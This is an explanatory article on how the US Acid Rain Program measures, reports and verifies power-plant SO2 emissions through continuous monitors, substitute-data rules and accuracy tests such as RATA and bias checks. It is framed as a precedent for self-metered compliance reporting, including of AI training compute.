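# Continuous Emissions Monitoring under the US Acid Rain Program as a Precedent for Automated Compliance Reporting

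## Why the Acid Rain Program needed continuous measurement

The Acid Rain Program limits the sulfur dioxide (SO2) that US power plants emit. Congress created it in Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. Most of the emissions it covers come from plants that continuously monitor their own smokestacks, record emissions for every hour of operation and report them to EPA electronically each quarter. EPA uses these figures to calculate what each plant owes. Plants have reported data from thousands of boilers and turbines since the mid-1990s, so the program offers a long record for studying how a government might track other things that firms would have to meter themselves, such as the computing power used to train AI models.

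Acid rain forms when SO2 and nitrogen oxides (NOx) from burning fuel react with water and oxygen in the atmosphere, producing weak sulfuric and nitric acid. The acid falls in rain, snow and fog or settles as dry particles, and it harms lakes, streams, forest soils and buildings. According to *Reducing power sector emissions under the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (LaCount, Haeuber and colleagues, 2020), the issue emerged in the United States in the early 1970s, and a federal research effort then spent a decade and $570 million documenting the link to SO2 and NOx. Power plants were the obvious target because electric utilities produced about 70 percent of SO2 emissions in 1985, nearly all of it from coal, according to a review of *Markets for Clean Air*, Ellerman and colleagues' 2000 book on the program.

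### The cap and the allowance

Congress set a national ceiling and left the plants to divide the work of meeting it. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* limits EPA to issuing allowances for 8.90 million tons of SO2 a year from 2000 onward. (EPA itself gives the cap as 8.95 million tons, presumably because Congress left some extra allocations outside the 8.90.) Each allowance authorizes its holder to emit one ton. EPA gives allowances to existing plants for free. Owners may sell them to anyone or save them for later years, but may not use them before the year for which EPA issued them. Congress specified that an allowance is not a property right, so the government can limit or cancel it.

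Each owner's main duty is to hold, at the end of the year, at least as many allowances as the tons of SO2 its unit (one boiler or turbine with its generator) emitted. EPA compares the two numbers and retires the used allowances, and an owner who comes up short pays a fixed penalty on every excess ton. The SO2 program sets no ceiling for individual units, so a utility may burn more coal from one year to the next if it has enough allowances and meets the other air-quality rules that apply to the plant. Trading is meant to let the cuts happen where they cost least. A plant that can clean up cheaply cuts more than its share and sells the spare allowances to one that cannot.

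The program began in 1995 with the largest and dirtiest coal units, mostly in the East. In 2000 it expanded to smaller coal units and to units burning oil and gas, across the 48 contiguous states. Broadly, it covers any unit that burns fossil fuel, serves a generator of more than 25 megawatts and produces electricity for sale. The latest count, in EPA's *Progress Report* (2024), is 3,236 units at 1,135 power plants in 2023.

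### What trading changed

American regulators had traditionally controlled a smokestack by setting an emission standard, which the Clean Air Act defines as a limit on the "quantity, rate, or concentration" of emissions, as the National Research Council's *Air Quality Management in the United States* (2004) explains. A typical standard limits the rate, measured in pounds of SO2 per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. Regulators can check a rate with an occasional test, in which a crew puts a probe in the stack for a few hours while the plant runs normally. If the rate is below the limit, the plant passes, and regulators assume that it runs much as it did during the test until the next one.

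That assumption is a bit weak even for an emission rate, and it fails for total emissions. Two identical units with identical test results will emit very different tonnages if one runs 8,000 hours in the year and the other 4,000. A test on a good day also misses the hours when a plant is starting up or its pollution controls have broken down. Calculating the total requires knowing the emissions in every hour and adding them up.

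Trading also gives every owner a financial reason to under-report emissions. Under a rate limit, a plant that passes comfortably gains nothing from a lower reading. In a market, even the cleanest plant gains, because its owner can sell any allowances left over at the end of the year. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte of EPA, 2006) gives the highest bid in EPA's 2004 spot auction as $300 per allowance. At that price, an owner who left 1,000 tons unreported would have gained $300,000. An owner also gains when an instrument accidentally reads a few percent low, and so has little reason to look for the fault.

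When an owner fails to report a ton of emissions, the allowance that should have covered it can cover a ton somewhere else, so two tons are emitted on one allowance. If every plant in the country undercounted by 5 percent and together they held exactly 8.90 million allowances, reported emissions would match the cap, but real emissions would be about 9.37 million tons, some 470,000 above it. Plants that had honestly cut their emissions would meanwhile find fewer buyers for their spare allowances, at a lower price. Schakenbach and his co-authors compare the system to a currency. The comparison is fair because holders accept an allowance at face value only if they believe that other people's tons are counted as strictly as their own. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), an introduction to the monitoring regulation, describes the aim as making a ton from one source equal to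 a ton from any other.

The count of emissions has to be complete as well as accurate. Schreifels's EPA training slides, *Emission monitoring, reporting, and verification (MRV) for U.S. cap and trade programs*, tie completeness to the environmental goal, which is a total, and to fairness, because each source must surrender allowances for the tons it reports. For the same reasons, a plant must report a figure even for hours when its monitor was broken. Otherwise, it could emit during those hours without surrendering allowances.

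Title IV's NOx rules offer a partial comparison, because Congress kept the older approach of setting rate limits for certain coal units and created no national market. EPA requires continuous NOx measurement from those units too, so continuous monitoring is compatible with a rate limit, but only a market in tons depends on it. The United States had already tried looser emissions trading in the 1970s, when regulators let plants in polluted cities increase emissions if others made cuts. According to *Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading*, these ad hoc schemes lacked enforceable systems for monitoring and tracking emissions.

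### Monitors instead of fuel records

A power plant's total SO2 emissions could be estimated more cheaply from the weight and sulfur content of its coal. Nearly all the sulfur leaves the plant as SO2, which weighs twice as much as the sulfur in it. A plant that burns 1,000 tons of coal with 2 percent sulfur burns 20 tons of sulfur and emits slightly less than 40 tons of SO2, because a little of the sulfur stays in the ash. *Interstate Air Pollution Control Using Economic-Based Air Pollution Controls*, a legal text, describes sulfur as the obvious first candidate for economic controls in the early 1970s, partly because it is measurable before combustion, so "stack monitoring is not necessary."

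The fuel-based method has weaknesses for coal. Schreifels recommends direct measurement where the sulfur content of the fuel varies, where the amount of fuel is hard to measure accurately, or where a plant captures pollution after burning, and a coal plant may well meet all three conditions. The last condition causes the most serious problem. If a scrubber, which removes SO2 from the exhaust gas before it reaches the stack, slips from 95 percent removal to 90 percent, emissions double but the coal records don't change. LaCount and her co-authors report that the share of operating coal capacity with scrubbers or similar controls rose from 24 percent in 2000 to 82 percent in 2019, so fuel-based accounting would have become less reliable as the plants got cleaner.

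In the monitoring section of the U.S. Code, Congress required owners to install a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) on each unit. A CEMS consists of the instruments and software that sample, measure and record what leaves the smokestack. Owners may use another method only if it provides information with the same precision, reliability, accessibility and timeliness, and EPA has approved few petitions on that ground. EPA also made a standing exception for oil and gas units, which may calculate SO2 from metered fuel and periodic sampling. Those fuels usually contain little sulfur, so the exception covers little of the SO2 emitted. LaCount et al. found that CEMS measured 99 percent of the SO2 that plants reported in 2019.

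Broadly, utilities wanted the freedom to choose between scrubbers, low-sulfur coal, and buying allowances, without an official prescribing equipment plant by plant. They saw monitors mostly as an expense, and fuel records would have cost less. Environmental groups wanted the cuts to be real, and many distrusted the idea of selling permission to pollute. A hard cap with a monitor on every large stack partly addressed their concerns. LaCount and her co-authors, who worked at EPA, argue that the flexibility of trading allowed Congress to pursue deeper reductions than anyone had thought feasible under the traditional approach. On that view, monitoring made possible the flexibility that allowed a stricter cap.

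The argument over cost continued after the statute passed. Burtraw and Swift (1996), an economics researcher and an environmental lawyer, judged the program a success in its first years but still asked for more flexibility to test other effective monitoring technologies.

The program also required monitors before it required allowances, which gave owners and EPA some practice at producing emissions data before money depended on it. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the first group of units had to have certified monitors in place by November 15, 1993, more than a year before they needed their first allowances. Coal units in the second group had until January 1, 1995, five years before the cap applied to them.

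### Emissions since 1990

Total emissions have fallen greatly. LaCount et al. give figures for the power sector up to 2019. EPA's *Emission Reductions* (2016) gives a 2014 total for Acid Rain Program units, and EPA (2024) gives a 2023 total that also includes units under the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, a later trading program in part of the country. The available 2025 figure covers only coal plants and comes from Reilly (2026), *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, a news report based on EPA data.

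| Year | SO2, million tons | Plants counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 15.73 | Power sector | LaCount and colleagues |
| 1995 | 11.83 | Power sector | LaCount and colleagues |
| 2005 | 10.22 | Power sector | LaCount and colleagues |
| 2014 | 3.1 | Acid Rain Program units | EPA |
| 2019 | 0.97 | Power sector | LaCount and colleagues |
| 2023 | 0.65 | Acid Rain and Cross-State programs | EPA |
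| 2024 | 0.60 | Coal plants only | Reilly |
| 2025 | 0.71 | Coal plants only | Reilly |

The 1990 figure predates the program's monitors, so the first step in the series mixes measurement methods, but a 96 percent fall is far too large for that to matter. It is harder to determine how much of the fall the Acid Rain Program caused. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* credits the program along with later power-plant rules and a rapidly changing energy sector. By 2014 emissions were only about a third of the cap, so the cap itself can hardly have pushed them lower after that.

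In 2025, SO2 emissions from coal plants rose 18 percent, from about 597,000 to 705,000 tons, while coal-fired generation rose 13 percent. The environmental group NRDC, in *Coal Pollution Spiked After Trump Administration’s “Free Pass to Pollute”*, called the emissions increase the second-largest in 30 years and blamed plant owners for running their pollution controls less. An EPA spokesperson told Reilly that picking out one year was misleading.

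### Telemetry, self-reporting, verification and compliance evidence

Some of the tons in that 2025 total may never have been emitted. The Limestone plant in East Texas reported about 4,500 tons of SO2 in 2024 and about 17,000 in 2025. A spokesperson for the plant's owner, NRG Energy, told Reilly that the 2025 figure was wrong because a monitoring system had broken down and EPA's rules for filling in missing data had led the plant to report more than it emitted. NRG has an interest in this explanation. But the extra 12,500 tons are more than a tenth of the national increase, so if NRG is right, a noticeable part of the 2025 spike was never emitted.

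Telemetry is measurement that instruments record automatically and send to someone elsewhere. Self-reporting means the regulated firm reports its own conduct and is accountable for the report. Verification is a check by someone outside the firm against something other than the firm's word. Compliance evidence is whatever the law accepts as settling whether the firm has met its obligation.

According to NRG, the telemetry at Limestone failed, but the plant still had to report a number for every operating hour. For hours without valid data, it entered the deliberately high substitute value that the rules prescribe. EPA can verify that the plant applied those rules correctly, but that does not verify what the plant emitted while the monitor was down. Compliance is based on the reported total, so unless EPA accepts a correction, NRG needs allowances for all 17,000 tons, including any the plant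 did not actually emit.

A monitor can also err in the owner's favor, and that error is much harder to detect. If it reads 5 percent low, the telemetry and self-report are still complete, and the owner ends the year with spare allowances. The plant's own records may show nothing unusual. To catch the error, someone has to measure the same stack with a second instrument and compare the readings.

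## How a smokestack reading becomes hourly tons

A power plant calculates the weight of the SO2 it emits from two measurements, the share of the exhaust gas that is SO2 and the volume of gas that goes up the stack. Part 75, the federal rule on how covered plants must measure, test and report, requires an instrument for each measurement and a computer that combines the readings every hour. Many of the rule's details prevent the owner from choosing which readings count.

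### The instruments

The concentration monitor measures SO2 in parts per million (ppm). Usually, a probe draws a continuous sample out of the stack, and a line carries it to an analyzer in a climate-controlled shelter. The main difficulty is moisture, which condenses if the hot stack gas cools on the way and takes some of the SO2 with it. A plant can dry the sample first or keep the line and analyzer hot, though few keep them hot. According to EPA's guide to the rule, many plants dilute the sample with a large volume of purified air, which leaves it too dry for water to condense. If the system dilutes the gas a hundredfold, 400 ppm in the stack reaches the analyzer as 4 ppm, and the software multiplies the reading by 100. Some plants need no sampling line because they analyze the gas inside the stack, in some cases by sending a beam of light across it to a detector.

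The flow monitor measures the volume of gas. A common type sends pulses of sound diagonally across the stack, with the gas and against it, and calculates the speed of the gas from the difference in travel time. Multiplying the speed by the stack's cross-sectional area gives the volume. Hot gas expands, so the system converts the result to standard cubic feet, the space the gas would fill at 68°F and normal atmospheric pressure. Flow is the harder of the two quantities to measure well because a large stack may be 30 feet across, with gas moving faster in the middle than near the wall.

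Another monitor measures carbon dioxide (CO2) or oxygen. Boilers take in more air than they need to burn the coal, and the level of either gas indicates how much the extra air has diluted the exhaust. The SO2 tonnage doesn't depend on this reading, because extra air lowers the SO2 concentration and raises the flow in proportion. Plants need the reading for other figures they report, including heat input (the energy in the fuel burned) and the NOx rate, which Title IV limits for some coal units.

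All the readings go to the data acquisition and handling system, the computer that averages them, does the arithmetic and stores the results. When readings are missing, it inserts the substitute values the rule prescribes.

### What makes an hour valid

Under the eCFR's *General operating requirements*, the current text of this part of the rule, each gas and flow monitor must complete at least one cycle of sampling, analysis and recording every 15 minutes. An hourly average is valid only if the monitor has at least one good reading in each quarter of the hour in which the unit burned fuel. (A reading here generally means a one-minute average.)

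If a sampling line blocks at 2:29 and clears at 2:46, the analyzer has 43 minutes of good readings but none from the third quarter of the hour. The plant then has no valid SO2 concentration for that hour and has to report a substitute value. If the flow monitor kept working, its hourly average is still valid.

When the gap comes from calibration, other required quality checks or preventive maintenance, only two readings at least 15 minutes apart are needed. Without this exception, plants would lose data by carrying out required tests.

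The plant must average all the valid readings in the hour, so it can't drop the high ones. An owner who installs two monitoring systems on one stack must also designate one as primary and report its data whenever it is working properly, even if the backup reads lower. Backups range from a second certified system that runs all the time to a spare analyzer that the plant may use for up to 720 hours a year. EPA warns that going without a backup may save money at first but require more allowances later, since long gaps in the data lead to high substitute values.

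### The mass equation

J. J. Keller's *Appendix F to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the rule's conversion formulas, defines the terms of the SO2 calculation:

E = K × C × Q

E is the SO2 emission rate in pounds per hour, C is the hourly average concentration in ppm, and Q is the hourly average flow in standard cubic feet per hour. K is a constant, 1.660 × 10⁻⁷. A standard cubic foot of pure SO2 weighs about 0.166 pounds, so K is the weight in pounds of the SO2 in a standard cubic foot of gas at 1 ppm.

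Take an imaginary coal unit whose stack gas contains 400 ppm of SO2 and flows at 100 million standard cubic feet per hour. Then:

0.000000166 × 400 × 100,000,000 = 6,640 pounds per hour

That is 3.32 tons, at 2,000 pounds to the ton. If the unit runs for 8,000 hours a year under the same conditions, it emits 26,560 tons and needs one allowance for each ton. This would make it a very large source by today's standards, emitting about one and a half times the 17,000 tons that Limestone reported for 2025.

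If the unit burns fuel for only part of an hour, the system multiplies the hourly rate by that fraction, so half an hour of operation adds 3,320 pounds. It then adds the hours to get a quarterly total and the quarters to get an annual total.

Because the equation multiplies concentration by flow, a percentage error in either instrument changes the reported tons by the same percentage. If the flow monitor reads 5 percent low all year, the imaginary unit under-reports by 1,328 tons. If the concentration monitor also reads 5 percent low, the shortfall rises to about 2,590 tons.

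The equation needs a correction when the plant dries its sample. Flow monitors always measure the whole gas, including water vapor, but removing the water from a sample raises the measured concentration. If the imaginary unit's stack gas were 10 percent water vapor, an analyzer working on dried gas would read 444 ppm, and the equation would give about 7,380 pounds, 11 percent too much. Multiplying by 0.9, the dry share of the gas, corrects this to 6,640 pounds. A plant that dilutes its sample measures both concentration and flow on a wet basis, so it doesn't need this correction.

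Heat input comes from the same flow reading. Burning bituminous coal produces 1,800 cubic feet of CO2 per million Btu, according to the fuel factors in Appendix F. If CO2 makes up 12 percent of the imaginary unit's gas, the unit releases 12 million cubic feet of CO2 an hour, so its heat input is about 6,670 million Btu an hour. It therefore emits almost exactly one pound of SO2 per million Btu, which is plausible for a plant of about 670 megawatts burning low-sulfur coal without a scrubber.

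### Lighter methods for cleaner units

The exception for oil and gas units offers several cheaper methods, depending on how much the unit runs and emits.

Under Appendix D of the rule, any oil or gas unit may calculate its SO2 emissions and heat input from metered fuel use and periodic fuel samples. A plant may use its gas supplier's billing meter without a certification test if the meter gives hourly averages and the supplier has no corporate tie to the plant. The supplier would lose money if the meter read low, so catching that error doesn't depend on the plant alone.

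Between samples, the owner has to assume a sulfur content for the fuel, usually one that is too high. An owner whose worst oil sample last year contained 0.15 percent sulfur may use that figure for every hour of this year, but must raise it if a new sample is higher. For natural gas, the owner may skip the annual sulfur test if a supply contract sets a maximum, but must then assume the gas always contains that maximum, often 20 grains of sulfur per 100 cubic feet. (A grain is 1/7,000 of a pound.) For a gas unit that burns 2,000 million Btu an hour for 8,000 hours, that comes to roughly 457 tons of SO2 a year. Gas clean enough to count as pipeline natural gas, with no more than 0.5 grains, qualifies for a default rate of 0.0006 pounds per million Btu, and the same unit then reports 4.8 tons. A cheap test can therefore save the owner about 450 allowances.

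The default for pipeline gas is less cautious than it looks, because gas at the 0.5-grain limit would produce more than twice as much SO2 as the default assumes. The possible undercount at this unit is about 7 tons a year, which is small compared with the hypothetical coal unit's 26,560 tons.

Appendix E covers NOx from oil and gas peaking units, which run mainly when demand is high. To qualify, a unit must average no more than 10 percent of its maximum possible annual output over three years, and no more than 20 percent in any one of them. A test crew measures NOx at four levels of output, three times at each, and plots the emission rate against heat input. The data system then looks up the rate on that curve every hour, and a crew repeats the test every five years. The curve holds only while the unit burns fuel much as it did during the test, so operators must track excess oxygen in boilers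 and at least four other operating conditions in turbines. When these drift outside the tested range, the plant has to report substitute data for the hour, and if the drift lasts more than 16 operating hours in a row, it has to test again.

The simplest method, which requires no continuous monitoring, is for oil and gas units that emit no more than 25 tons of SO2 and less than 100 tons of NOx a year. The owner multiplies a default emission rate by the heat input, which can come from fuel records or from assuming that the unit ran at its maximum for the whole hour. A turbine rated at 500 million Btu an hour that runs at half load for half an hour burns 125 million, but its owner may report 500 million. For NOx, the owner can replace the default with a tested rate, but has to use the highest result from any level of output. If the unit has equipment that removes NOx after combustion, the owner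 generally can't report a rate below 0.15 pounds per million Btu, even if the test result was lower.

EPA's *Part 75 Policy and Technical Resources* describes safeguards against under-reporting in the alternative methods. In most cases the safeguard is a number set on the high side, so an owner who measures less has to hold more allowances. The owner can decide whether a better measurement is worth paying for, and EPA doesn't have to argue about it. Schakenbach and colleagues explain that EPA also sets stricter accuracy requirements for high emitters such as coal plants than for gas-fired peaking units. That seems right given the tonnages. EPA counts about 150 units on the simplest method, and if each emitted its full 25 tons of SO2, their total would be 3,750 tons, a seventh of what the imaginary coal unit emits.

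### What monitoring costs

The latest figures come from EPA's *Acid Rain Program under Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*, which the agency prepared to renew its authority to collect the data. Costs are in 2024 dollars, and the cost per unit below combines staff time, contractors, supplies and the annualized price of the equipment.

| Method | Units | Staff hours per unit, per year | Cost per unit, per year |
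|---|---|---|---|
| Full CEMS (SO2, NOx, CO2 and flow) | 460 | 530 | $111,000 |
| Fuel metering for SO2, CEMS for NOx | 2,324 | 395 | $73,200 |
| Fuel metering for SO2, correlation curve for NOx | 293 | 35 | $7,500 |
| Default rates for low emitters | 150 | 0 | $2,000 |

Full CEMS cost a unit about $49,000 a year for staff time, $32,000 for contractors and supplies, and $30,000 for equipment. Preparing the quarterly reports and answering EPA's queries adds about $12,000. Many units must also have an opacity monitor, which measures how much light the smoke blocks. Where the Acid Rain Program is the only reason for the monitor, it adds another $19,000. Without it, the hypothetical coal unit would pay about $123,000 a year, or less than $5 for each ton of SO2 it reports.

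The whole program costs $286 million and takes 1.76 million hours of work a year, according to EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a Federal Register notice. Permits and allowance trading account for well under 1 percent of that, so monitoring and reporting cost an average of about $88,000 per unit. Around $170 million is spent on the units in the second row of the table, which burn oil or gas and emit very little SO2. Their owners are paying mostly to measure NOx, so dividing their costs by tons of SO2 would give a misleadingly high cost per ton.

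The government's share of the cost is only about $4 million a year, including $2.5 million to run the data systems. The plants do nearly all of the measuring and pay for it themselves.

These estimates are fairly rough. EPA asked a sample of plants for their costs, got a limited response, and relied on cost models and earlier estimates for much of the rest. It also spread the price of the equipment over its working life at 7 percent interest, so a different rate would change the totals. The drop in hours is clearer than their exact number. They fell by about 3.6 percent from the previous estimate because coal units have closed and others have switched to gas and the cheaper methods that come with it.

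## How the monitors are tested

A plant that spends $111,000 a year on its monitors still has to show that they read correctly. Part 75 requires it to check them against known reference values before any reading counts and then for as long as the monitors run. The frequent tests are quick and use equipment at the plant. Once or twice a year, a test crew measures the same stack with separate instruments, which can expose errors that the quick tests miss.

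### Certification

The owner first sends EPA and the state a monitoring plan, at least 21 days before testing begins. The plan identifies each analyzer by make, model and serial number and gives the formulas the data system will use. After the tests, the owner has 45 days to apply for certification, and the reviewing agency has 120 days to approve or refuse. According to EPA's guide, if the agency doesn't answer in time, the monitors count as certified, provided they passed every test.

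For an SO2 monitor, technicians inject two gases of known concentration once a day for seven operating days. Each reading may differ from the true value by at most 2.5 percent of the monitor's span, which is the highest concentration the unit could plausibly emit, raised by up to 25 percent and rounded up. Many of the tests use the span as their scale. Technicians also time how long the monitor takes to respond when they switch gases. It fails if it takes more than 15 minutes, because it could not then complete a cycle in every quarter of the hour. The owner must also show that the data system calculates correctly and fills in the right values when readings are missing. The other certification tests for an SO2 monitor are repeated throughout its life.

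Readings provisionally count as valid from the hour the monitor completes its tests, while the agency reviews the application. If the agency refuses it, the readings lose their validity back to the start of testing, according to the certification section of the rule, which J. J. Keller reprints. An owner who replaces an analyzer or moves a sampling probe has to repeat most of the process.

After that, the SO2 and flow monitors are tested on a fixed schedule. The limits below come from J. J. Keller's copies of the rule's testing provisions, *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023) and *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023).

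| Test | Monitor | How often | Comparison | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | SO2 | Daily | Two known gases | Within 5% of span |
| Calibration error | Flow | Daily | Two reference signals | Within 6% of span |
| Interference check | Flow | Daily | None | No blockage or faulty sensor |
| Linearity check | SO2 | Quarterly | Three known gases | Within 5% of each gas's value |
| Leak check | Flow (pressure type) | Quarterly | None | No leak |
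| Flow-to-load test | Flow | Quarterly | Flow per megawatt at the last RATA | Average deviation of 15% or less |
| Relative accuracy test audit (RATA) | Both | Once or twice a year | Reference method | Relative accuracy of 10% or less |
| Bias test | Both | With each RATA | Reference method | Not significantly low |

### Daily tests

Once a day, normally while the unit is burning fuel, the plant injects a "zero" gas, with a concentration of no more than 20 percent of the span, and a stronger gas at 50 to 60 or 80 to 100 percent of the span. Each gas must pass through the filters, the conditioning equipment and as much of the probe as is practical, so the test covers the sampling system as well as the analyzer. Air leaking into the line will usually dilute the test gas, just as it dilutes the stack gas, and make the reading too low.

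The daily limit on a monitor's error is 5 percent of its span, twice the limit at certification. Because the limit is a percentage of the span, the error can be a larger percentage of the true concentration. For example, a monitor with a span of 1,000 ppm on a stack that usually contains 400 ppm could read 50 ppm low, an eighth of the true value, and still pass. EPA recommends, but doesn't require, that plants adjust a monitor whenever its error exceeds the certification limit. Many monitors correct themselves automatically after the test. For these, the plant must record either the reading before the correction or the size of the correction, so that an auditor can see how far the monitor had drifted.

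The daily test of a flow monitor uses reference signals, such as a pressure pulse or an electronic signal, because nobody can send a known volume of gas up a 30-foot-wide stack every morning. The test shows whether the instrument responds correctly to a given signal, but not whether the signal it gets from the stack represents the whole flow. A separate interference check tests for moisture, blocked lines and failed sensors.

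Passing the daily test validates the monitor's readings for the next 26 hours, which gives the plant two hours' leeway. If the next test isn't done by then, later readings don't count, even if the monitor is working perfectly. A unit that restarts after an outage may get a grace period of up to eight hours.

### Out-of-control periods

When a monitor fails a test, it enters an out-of-control period. During this period, the plant may not report the monitor's readings and must use a certified backup or another approved method, or else report substitute data. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the owner must correct the problem and repeat the test. The period ends when the monitor passes. If a monitor fails a daily test but is fixed and passes within the same hour, the plant can still report data for that hour, as long as it gets at least two valid readings after the pass.

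When a monitor fails a daily or quarterly gas test, the period of invalid readings starts with that test. Earlier readings remain valid, although the fault may well have begun before the test. This leaves about a day of doubtful readings for a daily test, and could leave three months or more for a quarterly test. A rule that cancelled earlier readings would remove the doubtful ones from the record, but it would also punish owners for finding faults, and they are best placed to find them.

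### Quarterly tests

The linearity check uses three gases, at roughly a quarter, a half and nine-tenths of the span. Technicians inject each one three times and never use the same gas twice in a row. The check can catch a monitor that is accurate at both points in the daily test but wrong between them, where most of its real readings may lie. The limit is also stricter than in the daily test, because it is a percentage of each gas's own value rather than of the span. On the monitor with a 1,000 ppm span, an error at 250 ppm may not exceed 12.5 ppm, compared with 50 ppm in the daily test.

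The plant may adjust the monitor before a linearity check but not during it, apart from routine corrections after a daily test. It may run trials with the gases first, and doesn't have to report them if the results are good enough. If they aren't, the trial counts as a failed attempt, so an owner can't keep running unreported trials until the monitor happens to pass.

A unit that runs for fewer than 168 hours in a quarter can skip the check, but not for more than three quarters in a row. An owner who misses the deadline for another reason, such as a boiler breakdown, gets another 168 operating hours to complete the check.

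Flow monitors that measure pressure differences need a quarterly leak check. Most flow monitors on power plants also have to pass a flow-to-load test, a calculation that the data system usually does by itself. A boiler needs a fairly steady amount of air for each megawatt its generator produces, so the ratio of stack flow to output should stay about the same from one quarter to the next. The system calculates this ratio for the hours when output was within 10 percent of its level at the last RATA and compares it with the ratio the test crew found then.

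The imaginary coal unit from the previous section sends 100 million standard cubic feet of gas up the stack per hour at about 670 megawatts, or roughly 149,000 cubic feet per megawatt. If its flow monitor drifted until the ratio was 130,000 cubic feet per megawatt, the deviation would be 13 percent. The monitor would pass under the usual limit of 15 percent, although the unit would be under-reporting its SO2 by 13 percent. The limit is 10 percent when the plant uses flow readings already corrected for bias, so the same drift would then fail. The test is crude, but it is cheap, and it compares the flow monitor with something the plant measures for a different purpose.

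A plant that fails may recalculate without the hours that don't represent normal operation, such as those when it burned a different fuel or its output was changing quickly. If it still fails, the flow readings become invalid from the start of the next quarter unless the owner uses a procedure that keeps them provisionally valid. The owner must investigate within 14 operating days or order a RATA.

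### The relative accuracy test audit

In a RATA, a test crew measures the stack gas with a reference method, an independent technique that EPA has approved, while the plant's own monitor runs as usual. For SO2, the crew normally brings an analyzer. The rule also allows a chemical method, in which the crew bubbles stack gas through a solution and sends the solution to a laboratory. Crews seldom if ever use this method, because the plant would have to wait for the laboratory results to find out whether its monitor had passed. For flow, the crew measures the gas speed at set points across the stack.

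The crew makes at least nine runs, each producing a pair of readings. It may make more and discard up to three, as long as nine remain. It tests gas monitors while the unit burns its normal fuel at a normal level of output. Most flow monitors need a RATA at the two most common levels of output each year, and at three levels at least once every five years.

EPA's *Overview* (2015), a chapter from a guide for operators, gives the formula for the result:

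RA = (|d| + |cc|) / RM × 100

RA is the relative accuracy, as a percentage. The crew subtracts the monitor's reading from the reference reading in each run, and d is the average of these differences. RM is the average reference reading. The confidence coefficient, cc, allows for the fact that nine runs are a small sample:

cc = t × S / √n

Here n is the number of runs, S is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is a value from a statistical table, 2.306 for nine runs. If the differences vary a lot from run to run, cc is large, which raises RA. A low RA is good, and to get one a monitor must be both close to the reference on average and consistent.

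Suppose the imaginary unit's monitor averages 400 ppm over nine runs and the crew's analyzer averages 412. In the individual runs, the crew's reading is higher by 2, 5, 7, 11, 12, 14, 16, 19 and 22 ppm. The average difference is 12, the standard deviation is about 6.6, and cc comes to about 5. The relative accuracy is then:

(12 + 5) / 412 × 100 = 4.1 percent

The limit is 10 percent, so the monitor passes. The EPA chapter gives a limit of 15 percent for flow monitors, but the current rule sets 10 percent for them too.

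The result also determines when the next RATA is due. An owner whose monitor scores between 7.5 and 10 percent must test again within two quarters, while a score of 7.5 percent or better extends this to four. Only quarters in which the unit runs for at least 168 hours count, but no more than eight calendar quarters may pass between tests. The imaginary unit's owner gets the longer interval and saves the cost of a second visit. Schakenbach and colleagues reported in 2006 that results were averaging 2.5 percent or better, so most owners probably qualified easily for the longer interval. An owner can also adjust the monitor shortly before a RATA, within limits and with a technical justification on file, so the results may make the monitor look more accurate than it is during the rest of the year.

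A percentage limit is hard to meet when the stack contains very little SO2. If the reference readings average 250 ppm or less, a monitor can instead pass if its average is within 15 ppm of theirs. At a plant with a good scrubber and 50 ppm in the stack, 15 ppm is 30 percent of the true value. The error involves fewer tons, and the bias test still applies, but the rule allows larger percentage errors at cleaner plants.

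### The bias test

Relative accuracy alone would let an owner under-report. A monitor that always read 9 percent low could pass the 10 percent limit, and the owner would surrender 9 percent fewer allowances every year. EPA therefore added a bias test, which uses the same nine runs. A monitor fails if the reference readings exceed its own by an average of more than the confidence coefficient, cc. A monitor with no real bias has no more than a 2.5 percent chance of failing.

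The imaginary unit's monitor passed the RATA but fails here, because 12 is more than 5. The owner can find the cause and fix it, which EPA prefers, or multiply all later readings by a bias adjustment factor until the next RATA:

BAF = 1 + |d| / CEM = 1 + 12 / 400 = 1.03

CEM is the monitor's average reading during the test. With a factor of 1.03, a reading of 400 ppm becomes 412, and reported hourly emissions rise from 6,640 to about 6,840 pounds. Over a year, the unit reports about 27,360 tons instead of 26,560 and needs about 800 more allowances, worth about $240,000 at the 2004 price of $300 each, money that could otherwise pay for repairs. EPA describes factors of 3 to 4 percent as typical when owners leave a bias uncorrected, and suggests that buyers who want to avoid this expense specify an unbiased system in the contract. The flow monitor has its own bias test and its own factor. If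 that were also 1.03, the two together would raise the reported tons by about 6.1 percent.

The factor applies only to later readings. If the monitor had been reading 3 percent low since the previous year's RATA, the plant would not have to go back and report the missing 800 tons.

A monitor that reads high gets no correction, because there is no correction factor below 1. If the readings were reversed, with the monitor averaging 412 and the reference 400, the unit would pass both tests, and its owner would keep surrendering allowances for about 800 tons a year that the unit never emitted. This is less unfair than it looks, because the owner can repair the monitor and, unlike the owner of one that reads low, has a financial reason to do so.

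The bias test is also forgiving. If the average difference had been 4 ppm, less than the cc of 5, the owner would have made no correction and would have under-reported by about 1 percent, or 270 tons a year. Inconsistent readings make the test more forgiving still. With the same 12 ppm difference but a cc of 13, the monitor would pass the bias test, and its relative accuracy would be 25/412, or 6.1 percent, still good enough for annual testing. The formulas do limit this. A monitor that passes the bias test must have a difference no larger than cc, and the two together can't exceed 10 percent of the reference, so the average difference can't be more than 5 percent. (The limit doesn't hold for low concentrations, where the monitor can pass on the 15 ppm rule.)

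It is hard to say whether the tests raise or lower the national emissions total. Owners have a reason to repair monitors that read high, but monitors that read slightly low can go uncorrected.

### Checking the gases and the testers

Most of these tests rely on calibration gas. The producer must certify the concentration in each cylinder to within 2 percent, with methods traceable to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory. If a cylinder labeled 500 ppm really contains 520, the plant will adjust its monitor to read 500 when the true value is 520, and the monitor will under-report by about 4 percent while passing every daily test. A RATA should reveal the error, but the test crew also calibrates its analyzer with cylinders. If those come from the same faulty batch, both instruments will read equally low and the RATA will miss the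 error.

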